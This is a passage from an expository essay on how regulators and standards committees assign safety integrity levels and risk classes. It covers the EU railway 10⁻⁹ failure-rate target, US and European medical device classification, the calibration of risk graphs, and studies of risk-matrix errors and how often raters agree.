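| 20 hazards, 1,000 hours of travel | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
| 20 hazards, one-in-a-hundred chance of death | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |

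Every number in this division involves judgement. The limit of 10⁻⁵ and the choice of one twentieth that produced it are both value judgements. The hours depend on which passengers the railway means to protect. A daily commuter may travel many times as far as the average passenger, so the Swiss engineers base the hours on heavy users.

The chance of death is an estimate that varies with speed, crowding and whether the driver notices the problem in time. It also depends on how long the hazard lasts, because a signal that stays wrong for an hour may endanger several trains. The number of hazards is partly a choice, since an analyst may count "points move under a train" and "points fail to lock" as one hazard or two. The hazards don't have to share the allowance equally, and a committee could give more of it to the one that is most expensive to control.

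### The manufacturers' proposal and the 2009 regulation

A supplier that wanted to sell the same signalling system in several countries had to satisfy each country's idea of tolerable risk. A 2004 EU directive called for common safety methods, and the European Railway Agency, an EU body that advises the Commission, had to develop them.

In April 2007 Jens Braband of Siemens presented what he called "an industrial view" in *A proposal for common safety methods for risk assessment in European Railways* (Braband, 2007). He suggested one harmonised criterion for technical systems, based on suppliers' existing practice. The manufacturers' association UNIFE had formally agreed to it by October, according to *A Harmonised Risk Acceptance Criterion for Technical Systems in European Railways* (Braband, 2007), in which Braband defended the criterion on technical, legal and economic grounds and by reference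 to existing standards.

The Agency sent the Commission its recommendation on 6 December 2007. According to *Common Safety Methods (CSM) on Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (Breyne, 2009), the Agency's working party included UNIFE, associations of train operators and track managers, and national safety authorities. A committee of member states approved the regulation in November 2008, and the EU published it in April 2009 as Regulation 352/2009.

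The regulation let a company making a significant change to the railway choose freely among three ways to show that a risk was acceptable: following a recognised code of practice, comparing the new system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. Comparison with an existing system is essentially the French principle, but the regulation did not choose between the national principles. The European Railway Agency's leaflet on the regulation, *Common Safety Method (CSM) on risk evaluation and assessment*, explains that the Agency built the method on practices already in use so that countries could keep their existing safety levels.

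The common number applied only to explicit estimates for technical systems. The European Railway Agency's *Collection of examples of risk assessments and of some possible tools*, a January 2009 guide, quotes the clause. If a failure has "credible direct potential for a catastrophic consequence", the company does not have to reduce the risk further once the failure rate is at or below 10⁻⁹ per operating hour.

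"Direct" means that nothing else would prevent the accident. The target therefore depends on how a railway uses a function as well as on what the function does. The guide's example is a train that tilts in curves. The target applies if the tilting system must keep the train from leaning into a tunnel wall or another obstacle, but not if it only makes passengers more comfortable, because its failure would then not be catastrophic. The Agency concluded that nobody could draw up a fixed list of functions that need 10⁻⁹.

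In June 2009 Breyne, who headed the Agency's safety assessment work, presented a table of severity and frequency that started from 10⁻⁹ for the worst accidents. The task force had settled on that figure but was still discussing how much the tolerable frequency should rise as accidents became less severe. It had also found no evidence that 10⁻⁹ was a suitable starting point for changes in how people operate the railway.

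### The 2013 proposals and the objections

The Commission asked the Agency in October 2010 to revise the regulation and add criteria for less severe accidents. The Agency had to check that the new numbers would not lower existing safety levels, and this took much longer than expected. The Commission therefore issued a revised regulation in April 2013 with the single 10⁻⁹ criterion unchanged.

An impact assessment for that revision had stressed the importance of adding more criteria, but there was little outside evidence of their effect. The Swiss consultancy EBP tried the proposed criteria on one Swiss and one German railway case. EBP's *Impact of the new risk acceptance criteria for technical systems* says their application in practice is still vague and their full effect on safety is impossible to foresee.

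The Agency circulated a proposal with three targets in 2013. The final regulation of 2015 kept two of them, and narrowed both:

| Worst credible result of a failure | 2009 regulation | 2013 proposal | 2015 regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people affected, several deaths | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| One or very few people affected, at least one death | none | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| One person severely injured, no deaths | none | 10⁻⁷ | none |
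| Light injuries only | none | 10⁻⁵ | none |

Safety engineers discussed the proposal on a mailing list in June 2013. In *Who applies risk acceptance principles*, Sheppard (2013), of the train maker Bombardier, wrote that one country could already accept another's approvals, but that national approaches differed so much that a supplier almost had to write a new safety case each time. In the same discussion, Javier Echarte of the engineering firm Altran said that the "old paradigm" of 10⁻⁹ made no sense to him. He would have preferred a properly adjusted risk matrix, which grades combinations of severity and frequency.

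Redmill (2013), in *Who applies risk acceptance principles*, objected on legal grounds. British law requires companies to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", and meeting a numerical target does not end that duty. The British regulator publishes numerical thresholds, but they indicate when a company should change how it assesses a risk, not when it may stop reducing it. Under the Agency's wording, a company at 10⁻⁹ could refuse a further improvement even if it cost almost nothing.

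### Where 10⁻⁹ came from

John Spriggs, of the British air traffic company NATS, wrote on the mailing list that the numbers in the 2013 proposal matched targets derived for large aeroplanes at least forty years earlier. He said he would like to see the justification for using them on railways.

In *Rapid Risk Assessment of Technical Systems in Railway Automation*, Braband (2012) described the rail criterion as similar to the one civil aviation uses for accidents that destroy an aircraft.

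Aviation regulators had reached 10⁻⁹ by a calculation set out in their certification guidance for large aeroplanes. Historical records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one in 10⁷ hours. The regulators then assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 possible system failures that could each cause a catastrophe, a figure they admitted was arbitrary. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 100 gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each failure.

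This is the same kind of calculation as the example with 20 hazards. Its result depends on aviation's accident record in the mid-twentieth century and on a round number of failures per aeroplane, neither of which describes a railway. Unlike an aeroplane in flight, a train can also stop when a fault appears.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour also had support from the rail standards, which, like IEC 61508, allow no lower failure rate to be claimed for a single system. In its 2009 guide, the European Railway Agency used this limit to argue that regulators could not sensibly demand a lower rate. If a function needs one, designers following EN 50129 must split the function into independent parts or combine it with other protection.

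The guide also includes a calculation meant to show that 10⁻⁹ was achievable. Two computers that check each other fail dangerously only if the second fails before the system detects the first failure. The combined rate is roughly λ²T, where λ is the failure rate of each computer and T is the time needed to detect a failure. With λ at 10⁻⁴ per hour and T at ten minutes, the guide gives a result of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. But ten minutes is a sixth of an hour, so the correct result is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, which is above the target.

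The slip does not invalidate the argument. Detection usually takes well under a second, according to the guide, and even a full second would give about 3 × 10⁻¹². However, the formula covers only random failures in independent computers, and the guide warns that a shared power supply or input could disable both at once.

### From acceptance criteria to design targets

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) settled the two remaining numbers. The target is 10⁻⁹ per operating hour for a failure that could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, which typically affects a large number of people and kills several. It is 10⁻⁷ per operating hour for a failure that could lead directly to a critical accident, which typically affects very few people and kills at least one.

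The tolerable rate for a catastrophic accident is 100 times lower than for a critical one, and countries had drawn the line between the two categories differently. Bianco and colleagues noted that Italian railway rules had treated a single death as catastrophic, while EN 50126 called it critical. Under the 2015 definitions, an accident that kills one person is critical. On the SIL table, the critical rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ falls in SIL 2, and the catastrophic rate of 10⁻⁹ falls in SIL 4.

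The regulation also renamed the numbers from "risk acceptance criteria" to "harmonised design targets". The Commission said it wanted to separate the risks of technical systems from operational risks and the overall risk of the railway. In doing so, it conceded that a failure rate for one function cannot show whether a railway is acceptably safe.

A calculation with the earlier figures shows why. If a function fails at 10⁻⁹ per hour and every failure kills, a passenger who travels for 500 hours a year runs a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year from that function. Twenty such functions reach the German limit of 10⁻⁵, and the regulation does not restrict how many functions a railway may have. Under the looser target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a single function can exceed a limit. If its failure always kills the driver, a driver who spends 1,600 hours a year in the cab would run a risk of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is above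 the Swiss limit for drivers.

The regulation therefore forbids using the numbers as targets for a whole national railway or for purely mechanical parts such as axles. *Guideline for the application of harmonised design targets (CSM-DT) for technical systems* (Jovicic, 2017), the Agency's guide to the new rules, adds that the numbers do not apply to operational or organisational changes and that companies do not have to use them. According to the guide, the railway is too complex and varied for anyone to define an overall criterion at present.

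Changing the name did not resolve Redmill's objection. Both targets still carry the wording that the risk "does not have to be reduced further", so the numbers still mark where risk reduction can stop. However, besides meeting the rate, the company must control systematic failures through a suitable development process and record the conditions under which the system is safe to use.

The numbers mainly affect trade between countries. They are the strictest targets a country can require before it recognises a risk assessment from another. A country may demand more through a formal national rule, but only to preserve its existing level of safety. A company may use a looser target in a particular country if it can show that safety there will not fall. Manufacturers thus got a predictable upper limit on what most customers could demand, while each country kept some room for its own level of safety.

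The regulation also requires that minor changes in the assumptions behind a risk estimate not lead to significantly different requirements. This is hard to reconcile with a table of levels. In the worked example, the twenty-first hazard lowered the tolerable rate by only 5 percent but moved the function from SIL 3 to SIL 4.

Few changes to the railway reach this stage, because the common method applies only to changes that companies class as significant. Jovicic (2018), in *Report on the Return of EXperience (REX)*, found that companies classed fewer than 5 percent of changes this way, and that only a small minority of companies understood the method well and applied it correctly. The survey received replies from only 38 of the 115 authorities and assessment bodies that the Agency consulted. Jovicic also reported a shortage of people qualified in railway risk assessment, which gave companies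 a reason to keep classing safety-related changes as not significant.

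## Sorting by panel or by written rule: medical device classes

Medical devices range from tongue depressors to pacemakers, and for many of them a tolerable failure rate per hour would mean little. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe classified them without a formula and put the classes in law instead of leaving them to a standards committee. The US Congress had panels of experts judge each type of device, while European lawmakers wrote general rules that manufacturers apply to their own products.

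### Three classes in the 1976 law

Until 1976 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could act against most dangerous or mislabelled devices only after they were on sale. In the early 1960s anyone who understood the electronics could sell a pacemaker without standardised testing, according to Congress's audit office (GAO, 1983). Pressure for a law grew in the 1970s. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) mentions the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to at least 16 reported deaths by 1975.

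Manufacturers wanted a law too, because courts had begun to let FDA treat some devices as drugs and nobody could predict which would be next. O'Reilly (2019), a professor at the University of Cincinnati, was the junior member of an informal group that negotiated for the industry. Samuel and Munsey (1976) recorded in *Proceedings of the Educational Conferences on Medical Device Legislation* that the trade associations told their members they had exerted "considerable influence", especially on the early drafts.

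The U.S. Congress, in the *Medical Device Amendments of 1976*, created three classes:

- **Class I:** general controls, such as registration, accurate labels and good manufacturing practice, are enough to keep the device safe and effective. Bandages and canes are examples.
- **Class II:** general controls are not enough, but people know enough about the device to write a performance standard for it. Examples are hearing aids and catheters.
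- **Class III:** nobody knows enough to rely on either, and the device supports life, is important for preventing harm to health or may present an unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must prove that it is safe and effective before selling it. Pacemakers and replacement heart valves belong here.

A device's class therefore depends on how much is known about it as well as how dangerous it is. A life-supporting device can be in Class II if a standard would control its risks. A medical device can move down a class when people learn more about it, whereas a railway function needs the same safety integrity level however well engineers understand it.

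### How the panels sorted existing devices

Each panel covered one field of medicine and included doctors, engineers and scientists. It also had one representative of manufacturers and one of consumers, neither of whom could vote. Trade, scientific and consumer organisations could nominate members. The panels advised FDA, which made the decision. For implants and life-supporting devices, Congress told the panels to recommend Class III unless they could explain why a lower class was enough.

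FDA began forming panels in 1973, before the law passed, and by mid-1976 they had provisionally sorted about 98 percent of the devices on their lists. In a talk that Samuel and Munsey printed, James Hulse of the manufacturer Becton, Dickinson reported that the panels had put 44 percent of devices in the lowest class, 50 percent in the middle and 4 percent in the highest. The panels differed widely. The cardiovascular panel put nothing in the lowest class and 14 percent in the highest, while the panel for general and plastic surgery put nothing in the highest.

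Some of that difference is reasonable, since devices for the heart are more dangerous than most. But FDA was concerned enough about uniformity to give the panels a "logic tree", a series of questions leading to a class, so they were already working partly by written rule. Hulse described the tree in the same proceedings, and a 2002 version survives as FDA's *General Device Classification Questionnaire*. Its first three questions cover life support, importance to health and unreasonable risk. A "yes" to any of them rules out Class I, and the choice between II and III then depends on whether enough information exists to write special controls. This is stricter than the 1976 law, which allowed any device into Class I if general controls were sufficient.

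A mid-1970s market survey had found 1,000 firms selling 8,000 devices, according to *Commemorating the 40th Anniversary* (2017). The panels and FDA grouped the market into about 1,700 types and put 1,093 of them in Class II. One expert who had helped draft the law told GAO that nobody had expected so many in that class. Others suggested that people offered three choices tend to pick the middle one, and that panel members had not understood what Class II would entail. Some panels had also judged whether a device could injure a patient rather than whether it probably would.

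Each type of Class II device was supposed to have a mandatory performance standard. FDA estimated that one standard would take about 40 staff-years, and it issued none between 1976 and 1990. In practice, it regulated Class II devices with the general controls of Class I, and one of GAO's experts said the two classes differed only in how FDA thought of them.

### The 510(k) route for similar devices

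Congress also placed every new device in Class III unless it was "substantially equivalent" to a type already on the market. Without this exception, companies already selling a device would have faced no new competitors until FDA reviewed it, so they would have had good reason to delay the review. Section 510(k) of the amended statute required manufacturers to notify FDA 90 days before selling a new product, and they used this notice to claim equivalence.

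Congress did not define equivalence. A House committee wrote that it should cover more than identical copies but not every product with the same purpose. FDA read the term broadly and let manufacturers rely on chains of comparisons. A 1982 device could qualify because it resembled a 1981 device, which had qualified because it resembled one from 1979. Even if each change was small, the last device could have little in common with the first. By the time of GAO's report, two pacemakers had gone through full approval and nearly 300 through 510(k).

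A finding of equivalence also did not show that a product was safe, because the panels had classified types of device without testing individual products. GAO described a company that wanted to sell a cassette for a pump that delivers fluids into patients. The company had not yet made one, so it sent FDA a photograph of a competitor's cassette and specifications modelled on it. FDA found the product substantially equivalent. When the company later made the cassette, FDA's tests found a design fault that endangered health.

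FDA had a strong practical reason to find devices equivalent rather than require full review. In 1987 it told Congress that a full application took more than 1,200 hours of staff time to review and a 510(k) notice about 20. It was receiving about 100 applications and more than 5,000 notices a year. The Institute of Medicine calculated that moving another 1 percent of new products to full review could have required 25 more employees. By the end of 1982, FDA had reviewed 17,209 notices and found about 98 percent of the devices equivalent.

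Of the 41 experts who gave GAO an opinion, nearly 63 percent wanted to change or abolish the 510(k) process and about 22 percent wanted to keep it. The defenders valued its speed. One, who had worked on a new kind of diagnostic test, said the test would not yet have been on the market if it had needed full approval. GAO had picked the experts for their knowledge of the field, and their opinions did not measure harm. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine recommended that FDA gather the information needed to replace 510(k).

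### The European rules of 1993

The European Union's *Council Directive 93/42/EEC of 14 June 1993 concerning medical devices* (1993) classifies devices by rules based on the vulnerability of the human body, so it needed no inventory of products. Although the directive belongs to the New Approach, these rules are in the law itself and not in a harmonised standard. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, counts 18 rules and four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III.

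For devices that enter the body, the main factors are the way in and the length of stay. The *Annex IX Classification Criteria* divide continuous use at 60 minutes and 30 days. Leaving aside exceptions, the rules give these classes:

| Way into the body | Under 60 minutes | Up to 30 days | Over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a natural opening | I | IIa | IIb |
| Through the skin, in surgery | IIa | IIa | IIb |

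The rules are stricter for some body parts, so a long-term implant in contact with the heart is in Class III. Other rules cover "active" devices, which run on electricity or another outside source of energy. An active device that delivers medicines, or delivers energy to treat patients, is in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if it does so in a potentially hazardous way. Any active device that no other rule covers is in Class I.

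Non-invasive devices start in Class I and move up only if a specific rule applies. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the Classification of Medical Devices* (2001) explain one such rule, for equipment that changes the composition of blood outside the body. This equipment is in Class IIb, unless it only filters the blood, spins it or exchanges gas or heat, in which case it is in Class IIa. A manufacturer can determine the class without knowing how often the equipment fails.

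If several rules fit a device, the strictest one applies. The rules depend on the manufacturer's stated intended purpose, so a company has some influence over its device's class through the claims it makes. For most Class I devices, the manufacturer declares compliance itself. Higher classes need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a government.

### From the Task Force to a grid for software

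Companies that sold devices on both sides of the Atlantic had to work with both systems. In 1992 regulators and trade associations from the United States, the European Community, Canada, Japan and Australia formed the Global Harmonization Task Force. Its study groups included members from both sides, who drafted guidance together, and each government then decided whether to use it. The Task Force's 2006 guidance on classification largely followed the European method, with rules based on contact, duration and energy. It had four classes:

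| Class | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Tongue depressor |
| B | Low to moderate | Hypodermic needle |
| C | Moderate to high | Lung ventilator |
| D | High | Heart valve |

The United States kept its own three classes, although FDA had taken part in the Task Force.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) later replaced the Task Force. *International Framework for Regulating Software as a Medical Device*, an article by the software company Auriga, calls it the "regulators-only successor". Its members were all regulators, but others took part in some of its drafting. An FDA official led the working group on software, which included regulators from seven other countries and, National Law Review reported, four industry groups and representatives of individual companies.

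The group's subject was software that has a medical purpose of its own and is not part of a physical device. Such software never touches the patient, so rules about contact and duration are little help. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) uses two other factors, the patient's situation and what people do with the software's output:

| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
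|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the greatest impact. As with the car industry's table, adding scores for the factors reproduces the grid. If each factor is scored from 1 to 3, a total of 6 gives IV, 5 gives III, 4 gives II and anything lower gives I. The columns work somewhat like controllability in a car, because a doctor who treats the output as one piece of information among several has more chance to catch an error. The grid has no factor for how often the software is wrong or how many people use it.

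Patel (2014), who chaired the working group, presented the framework in *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* as something for regulators to build into their own classifications. JD Supra pointed out that it did not change any country's law.

### The software classes of IEC 62304

A joint group from the IEC and ISO had already graded medical software on another basis. Their standard IEC 62304, published in 2006, has three safety classes, which depend on the worst harm that the software could contribute to:

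- **Class A:** no injury or damage to health is possible.
- **Class B:** injury is possible, but not serious injury.
- **Class C:** death or serious injury is possible.

The drafters removed software failure rates, a long-standing problem, from the decision. A developer must assume a 100 percent probability that the software will fail, and then consider what could happen to the patient. Under the first edition, the developer could lower the class by one step, from C to B or from B to A, only if a hardware safeguard reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Using a second piece of software as the safeguard did not justify a lower class.

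These classes determine how thoroughly a company must design, document and test its software, but not how a regulator reviews the product. A device in a middle legal class can therefore still contain Class C software.

### One insulin app under five schemes

Suppose a person with type 1 diabetes enters a blood sugar reading and the carbohydrates in a meal into a phone app. The app calculates an insulin dose, which the person injects with a pen. Too large a dose can cause unconsciousness or death. A second version of the app sends the dose straight to an insulin pump.

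| Scheme | App displays the dose | App controls the pump |
|---|---|---|
| US classes | II or III | II or III |
| EU directive of 1993 | I | IIb |
| Task Force, 2006 | A | C |
| IMDRF, 2014 | II to IV | Outside the grid |
| IEC 62304, 2006 | C | C, or B with a hardware safeguard |

Under the US questionnaire, the app cannot be Class I, because it is important for preventing harm to health. The choice between Class II and Class III depends on whether enough is known to write special controls. A company with a new app can answer this faster by checking whether an equivalent device is already on sale. FDA has cleared insulin dose calculators as Class II devices through 510(k).

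The European result changes most between the two versions. Software that drives another device takes that device's class, and an insulin pump is in IIb because it delivers a medicine in a potentially hazardous way. The version that only displays a number delivers neither energy nor medicine, so the last rule for active devices puts it in Class I. A notified body might argue that the app influences how the person uses the pen, but the rules do not clearly require that reading. Yet the same wrong number could kill the user of either version. The Task Force's rules have the same weakness. The EU added a separate rule for software in 2017.

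IMDRF's grid accounts for the danger that the European rules miss, but the app's category depends on how one reads the grid's terms. A dose that the user injects right away looks like treatment, though a manufacturer could argue that the app only helps someone use a medicine safely, which fits the middle column. The situation is critical if a wrong dose could quickly kill, and the framework also counts a serious situation as critical when lay people use the software without specialist support. The app is therefore in category III or IV. If a nurse supervised its use and the situation counted as serious, it would be in II or III. The pump version is outside the grid because its purpose is to drive a physical device.

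IEC 62304 gives the most consistent classification. The software could contribute to a death, so it is in Class C, even if a message tells the user to check the dose. A pump with a mechanical limit on each dose might lower the second version to Class B. The drawback is that an app that is wrong once in a million doses gets the same class as one that is wrong every day.

### Panels and rules compared

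Rules are much faster to apply. A European manufacturer could read the annex and classify a product the same day. The US panels finished in October 1977, but FDA did not complete the classification until 1988. Most of that delay arose because FDA had to publish each recommendation, collect comments and issue a regulation, and because its own reviewers repeatedly rewrote the standard wording. The original panels missed some types entirely. Undated FDA slides show a later panel still considering ten types that had been on sale before the 1976 law.

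The evidence on consistency is weaker because it includes no test in which several panels, or several notified bodies, classified the same devices. The two methods probably produce different kinds of inconsistency. A panel's decision covers every manufacturer of a device type, so two makers of the same type of catheter get the same class, but a heart panel and a surgery panel may judge similar risks differently. A written rule applies the same text to heart and hip devices, but each company and notified body interprets it separately. The European Commission (2005) listed differences in interpretation between notified bodies among the main problems with the directive.

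Companies can lobby under either system. Their main opportunity to influence written rules comes while officials are drafting them, whereas they can lobby panels over each new device. In 1976 Rodney Munsey of the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association advised companies to send the panels information about their own products, "or perhaps your competitors". His association and another tracked the panels for their members. Industry organisations still help to choose the panels' non-voting industry members, as a notice from FDA (2017) shows.

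There is little sign that this made the original panels lenient. Before 1976 they had met mostly in closed sessions that few manufacturers attended, and they then put more devices in Class II than FDA could handle. The consumer group Public Citizen had a different concern, that the bill might strengthen the position of the largest companies. Small firms had reason to share this concern, because a large company can more easily afford a full application. About 95 percent of the establishments registered with FDA had fewer than 500 employees.

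The two systems differ most in how they treat new products, and this difference comes more from their defaults than from the choice between panels and rules. An unfamiliar device starts in the strictest class in the United States, while in Europe a non-invasive or active device that no specific rule covers starts in the lowest. The European default let an insulin calculator into Class I because the drafters had been thinking about energy and contact with the body. A strict default like the American one protects patients only if the regulator has enough staff to apply it. Full review took about 60 times as much staff time as a 510(k) notice, and FDA avoided it by stretching the meaning of "equivalent".

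## Calibrating the scheme and trying it on real cases

The drafters of Europe's 1993 medical device rules did not have insulin calculators in mind, and the rules put them in the lowest class. A committee can find some gaps like this before it votes by calibrating the scheme, which means setting the cut points so that each level matches a stated tolerable risk. It can also have several teams grade the same cases and check whether they agree.

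### Calibrating a risk graph

The process industry calibrates its risk graphs with simple arithmetic. Suppose that the pressure in a vessel would climb out of control once in 10 years, that someone is nearby a tenth of the time, and that a person who is there has an even chance of dying. Without a safety function, the expected number of deaths is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻³ per year

If the company tolerates 10⁻⁵ deaths a year from this hazard, the safety function may fail on at most 10⁻⁵ ÷ (5 × 10⁻³) = 2 × 10⁻³ of demands, which is SIL 2. If the company tolerates 10⁻⁴, the limit is 2 × 10⁻², which is SIL 1.

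An engineer with a finished risk graph reads the level off the tree instead of doing this sum, often without knowing what target its designer used. IEC 61511, the IEC's standard for the process industry, has an informative annex on the method, with clauses on calibration and on who should be on the team. But according to *On the use of LOPA and risk graphs for SIL determination* (2014), each organisation must set its own tolerable risk for each process or facility. The consultancy Primatech adds that risk to individuals and risk to groups need separate calibrations.

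In *Practical Guidelines and Procedure for SIL Ranking Under IEC 61508/61511*, Wass (2004), a consultant at the engineering firm Aker Kvaerner, showed where one such target came from. He started from the British regulator's limit for a single industrial activity, which was one accident killing 50 people in 5,000 years. He aimed for the middle of the tolerable range, which is ten times safer, or one in 50,000 years. Under the regulator's scale, an accident that kills one person can happen 50 times as often as one that kills 50, so the whole site could have one single-death accident in 1,000 years. Wass assumed that a site has 100 scenarios that could each kill one person, so each could cause one death in 100,000 years, or 10⁻⁵ a year.

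Wass believed 100 scenarios was typical of many sites. With 10, the target for each would be 10⁻⁴. The vessel example uses the targets for 100 and 10 scenarios, so whether the vessel needs SIL 2 or SIL 1 depends on a guess about the number of hazards on the site. The rail calculation had the same weakness.

A cost test partly makes up for a loose target. Over 20 years, a scenario that just meets the target of 10⁻⁵ a year leaves 0.0002 expected deaths. At the £10 million per death that Wass used for high-hazard plants, a company should be willing to spend about £2,000 to remove most of that risk. At the looser target it should be willing to spend £20,000, which makes it harder to justify refusing a better safety function.

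The width of the grades also matters. Wass's graph has only two values for the chance that a person fails to avoid the harm, 1.0 and 0.1, so a team that believes the chance is 0.5 has to round. Rounding up gives the vessel a failure limit of 10⁻³, at the strict end of SIL 2, while rounding down gives 10⁻², at the strict end of SIL 1. Wass avoided this problem for frequency by placing the cut points away from the round numbers that people tend to estimate, so "once in 10 years" falls well inside a band that runs from 3 to 33 years.

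Even a well-calibrated graph depends on the people using it. Wass found that design teams often listed many features that seemed to prevent an accident, although some would fail together. Teams new to the standard also tended to discuss the shutdown system already on their drawings instead of asking how much risk reduction the hazard needed. He recommended a strong chair and an experienced risk assessor.

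### Ranking errors in risk matrices

In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that a risk matrix, the grid of severity and probability behind many schemes, can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells one of his examples, which uses the matrix in a US military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency grade. The first leak gets the lowest severity grade because each spill is tiny, so its overall rating is medium. The second leak is rated high. Yet the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

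A committee could fix this case by grading severity as fuel lost per week. Other errors will remain however carefully it defines the grades. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, points of equal risk lie on a curve, but the cells of a matrix have straight edges. Some hazards in a higher-rated cell will therefore be less risky than some in the lower-rated cell next to it.

Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains what Cox thought a matrix could still achieve. He set three conditions:

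- Every hazard in the top category is riskier than every hazard in the bottom category.
- A hazard that gets slightly more likely and more severe cannot jump from the bottom category to the top without passing through a middle one.
- Hazards of equal risk get the same rating, at least in the top and bottom categories.

Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix with three colours meets all the requirements. The cell with the highest probability and severity is red, every cell in the lowest row or column is green, and the other three are yellow. A catastrophe in the lowest probability class therefore always gets the lowest rating. Some committees may find this unacceptable, perhaps because they give extra weight to large accidents, as the Swiss railways do. They then have to give up the idea that risk is simply probability times severity.

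Matrices do worst when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common, as they often are after years of safety work. In a two-by-two matrix whose scales both run from 0 to 1 and divide at 0.5, a hazard with a severity of 0.6 and a frequency of 0.15 is rated medium because its severity is high, though its risk (severity times frequency) is only 0.09. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 is rated low, though its risk is 0.14. If every hazard's severity and frequency add up to 0.75, as in these two cases, the matrix ranks every pair of medium and low hazards in the wrong order, which is worse than ranking them at random.

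In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) looked for this effect in Canadian data on 12 infections that can spread through donated blood. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), but the matrix still ranked the low and medium risks correctly. They got a wrong ranking only after adding invented data points. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not base decisions on a matrix alone.

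This is only partly reassuring, because none of the 12 infections reached the upper half of the matrix and the researchers had assigned the severity values by judgement. The low category also covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers' use of logarithmic scales does help. If each grade is ten times the one below, a two-factor matrix that adds the grades can rank two hazards in the wrong order only when their totals differ by one.

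Krisper would replace matrices with numerical estimates that include their uncertainty. This would help an analyst compare hazards, but a standard with four levels of requirements would still need cut points between them. The estimates would also require data that many industries lack when they assign levels. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a compromise for public warnings, in which forecasters derive the warning level from a probabilistic forecast and evaluate the warnings afterwards. Committees that set integrity levels can rarely check them this way, because the failures they want to prevent seldom happen.

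### How far trained raters agree

*Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of how well 12 experts agreed on automotive integrity levels. Eight of them had taken part in international committee discussions on ISO 26262. In each of four rounds, three groups of four experts rated the same two failures of a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. Some members changed groups after the first and third rounds. Before the third round, the researchers handed out rules for turning facts such as speed and distance into severity and controllability classes.

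| Round | Rules provided | Pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes unexpectedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | No | QM, C and C | QM, A and A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A and A |

In the second round, one group thought ordinary quality control was enough for a pod that might run someone over, while the other two wanted ASIL C. Agreement improved only in the last round, and mainly on one failure. Even that improvement may have come from practice rather than the rules, because by then the experts had discussed the same two cases three times and moved between groups. The researchers had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose the highest class, but for the first failure, ratings of exposure varied more than ratings of either other factor.

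The trial was small, and the standard fits a driverless pod poorly because it requires a judgment of whether the driver can keep control. The researchers had also told the experts not to question the rules, so agreement would not have shown that the rules were right. Under the rules in one part of the table, a pod moving at under 11 km/h counted as harder to control than a faster one with the same distance and time to a collision.

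In a larger study, *From risks to requirements*, Malm, Venho-Ahonen and colleagues (2015) collected 299 ratings of 18 machinery cases from people in industry and research in the Nordic countries. Nine cases involved mobile machines such as loaders, and nine involved a robot cell. Raters assessed each case with both the SIL table in IEC 62061 and the risk graph in ISO 13849-1. The same rater reached equivalent levels with both methods only 51 percent of the time.

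Raters also disagreed when they used the same method. The published counts for the mobile machines imply that two raters picked at random would have given a case the same SIL about 44 percent of the time. If raters had ignored the cases and chosen levels at random in the same overall proportions, they would still have agreed about 35 percent of the time.

Even when most raters agreed with each other, their answer could differ from the published one. The nine machine cases came from examples in other standards, which suggested a level for each. For a loader that brakes suddenly and may crush a bystander, the suggested level was no SIL, but 15 of 19 raters chose SIL 2. For a machine that loses its steering, the suggested level was SIL 3, and again 15 of 19 chose SIL 2. The examples are not binding, so the raters were not necessarily wrong. They also spent only about 40 minutes on all nine cases.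 With the risk graph, raters matched the published level much more often when the case description was easy to read.

The SIL table caused part of the trouble. The examples put five of the nine machine cases at SIL 1, but raters chose that level in only 11 of their 93 ratings of those five. The table has three cells for SIL 1, and none are in the row for the highest severity. A careful analyst can nearly always imagine a way for a machine to kill someone, so raters chose that row for most cases and got a result of at least SIL 2.

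Malm and colleagues redrew the table with more cells for SIL 1 and applied it to the existing ratings from both experiments. The share of SIL 1 results rose from 13 to 43 percent, and the share of SIL 2 results fell from 54 to 34 percent. The new results closely matched those from the risk graph, though this did not show that either method was correct.

### Worked examples and shared catalogues

Committees have tried to reduce such differences by publishing answers that analysts can copy or compare with their own. In May 2015, SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers, first issued *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification*, a guide with a method and example ratings. It covers only collisions caused by systems that control a car's motion, such as steering and brakes. In the 2018 revision, SAE said its committee had put these systems first because their hazards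 generally get higher ASILs. SAE revised the guide again in October 2023 and kept that limit.

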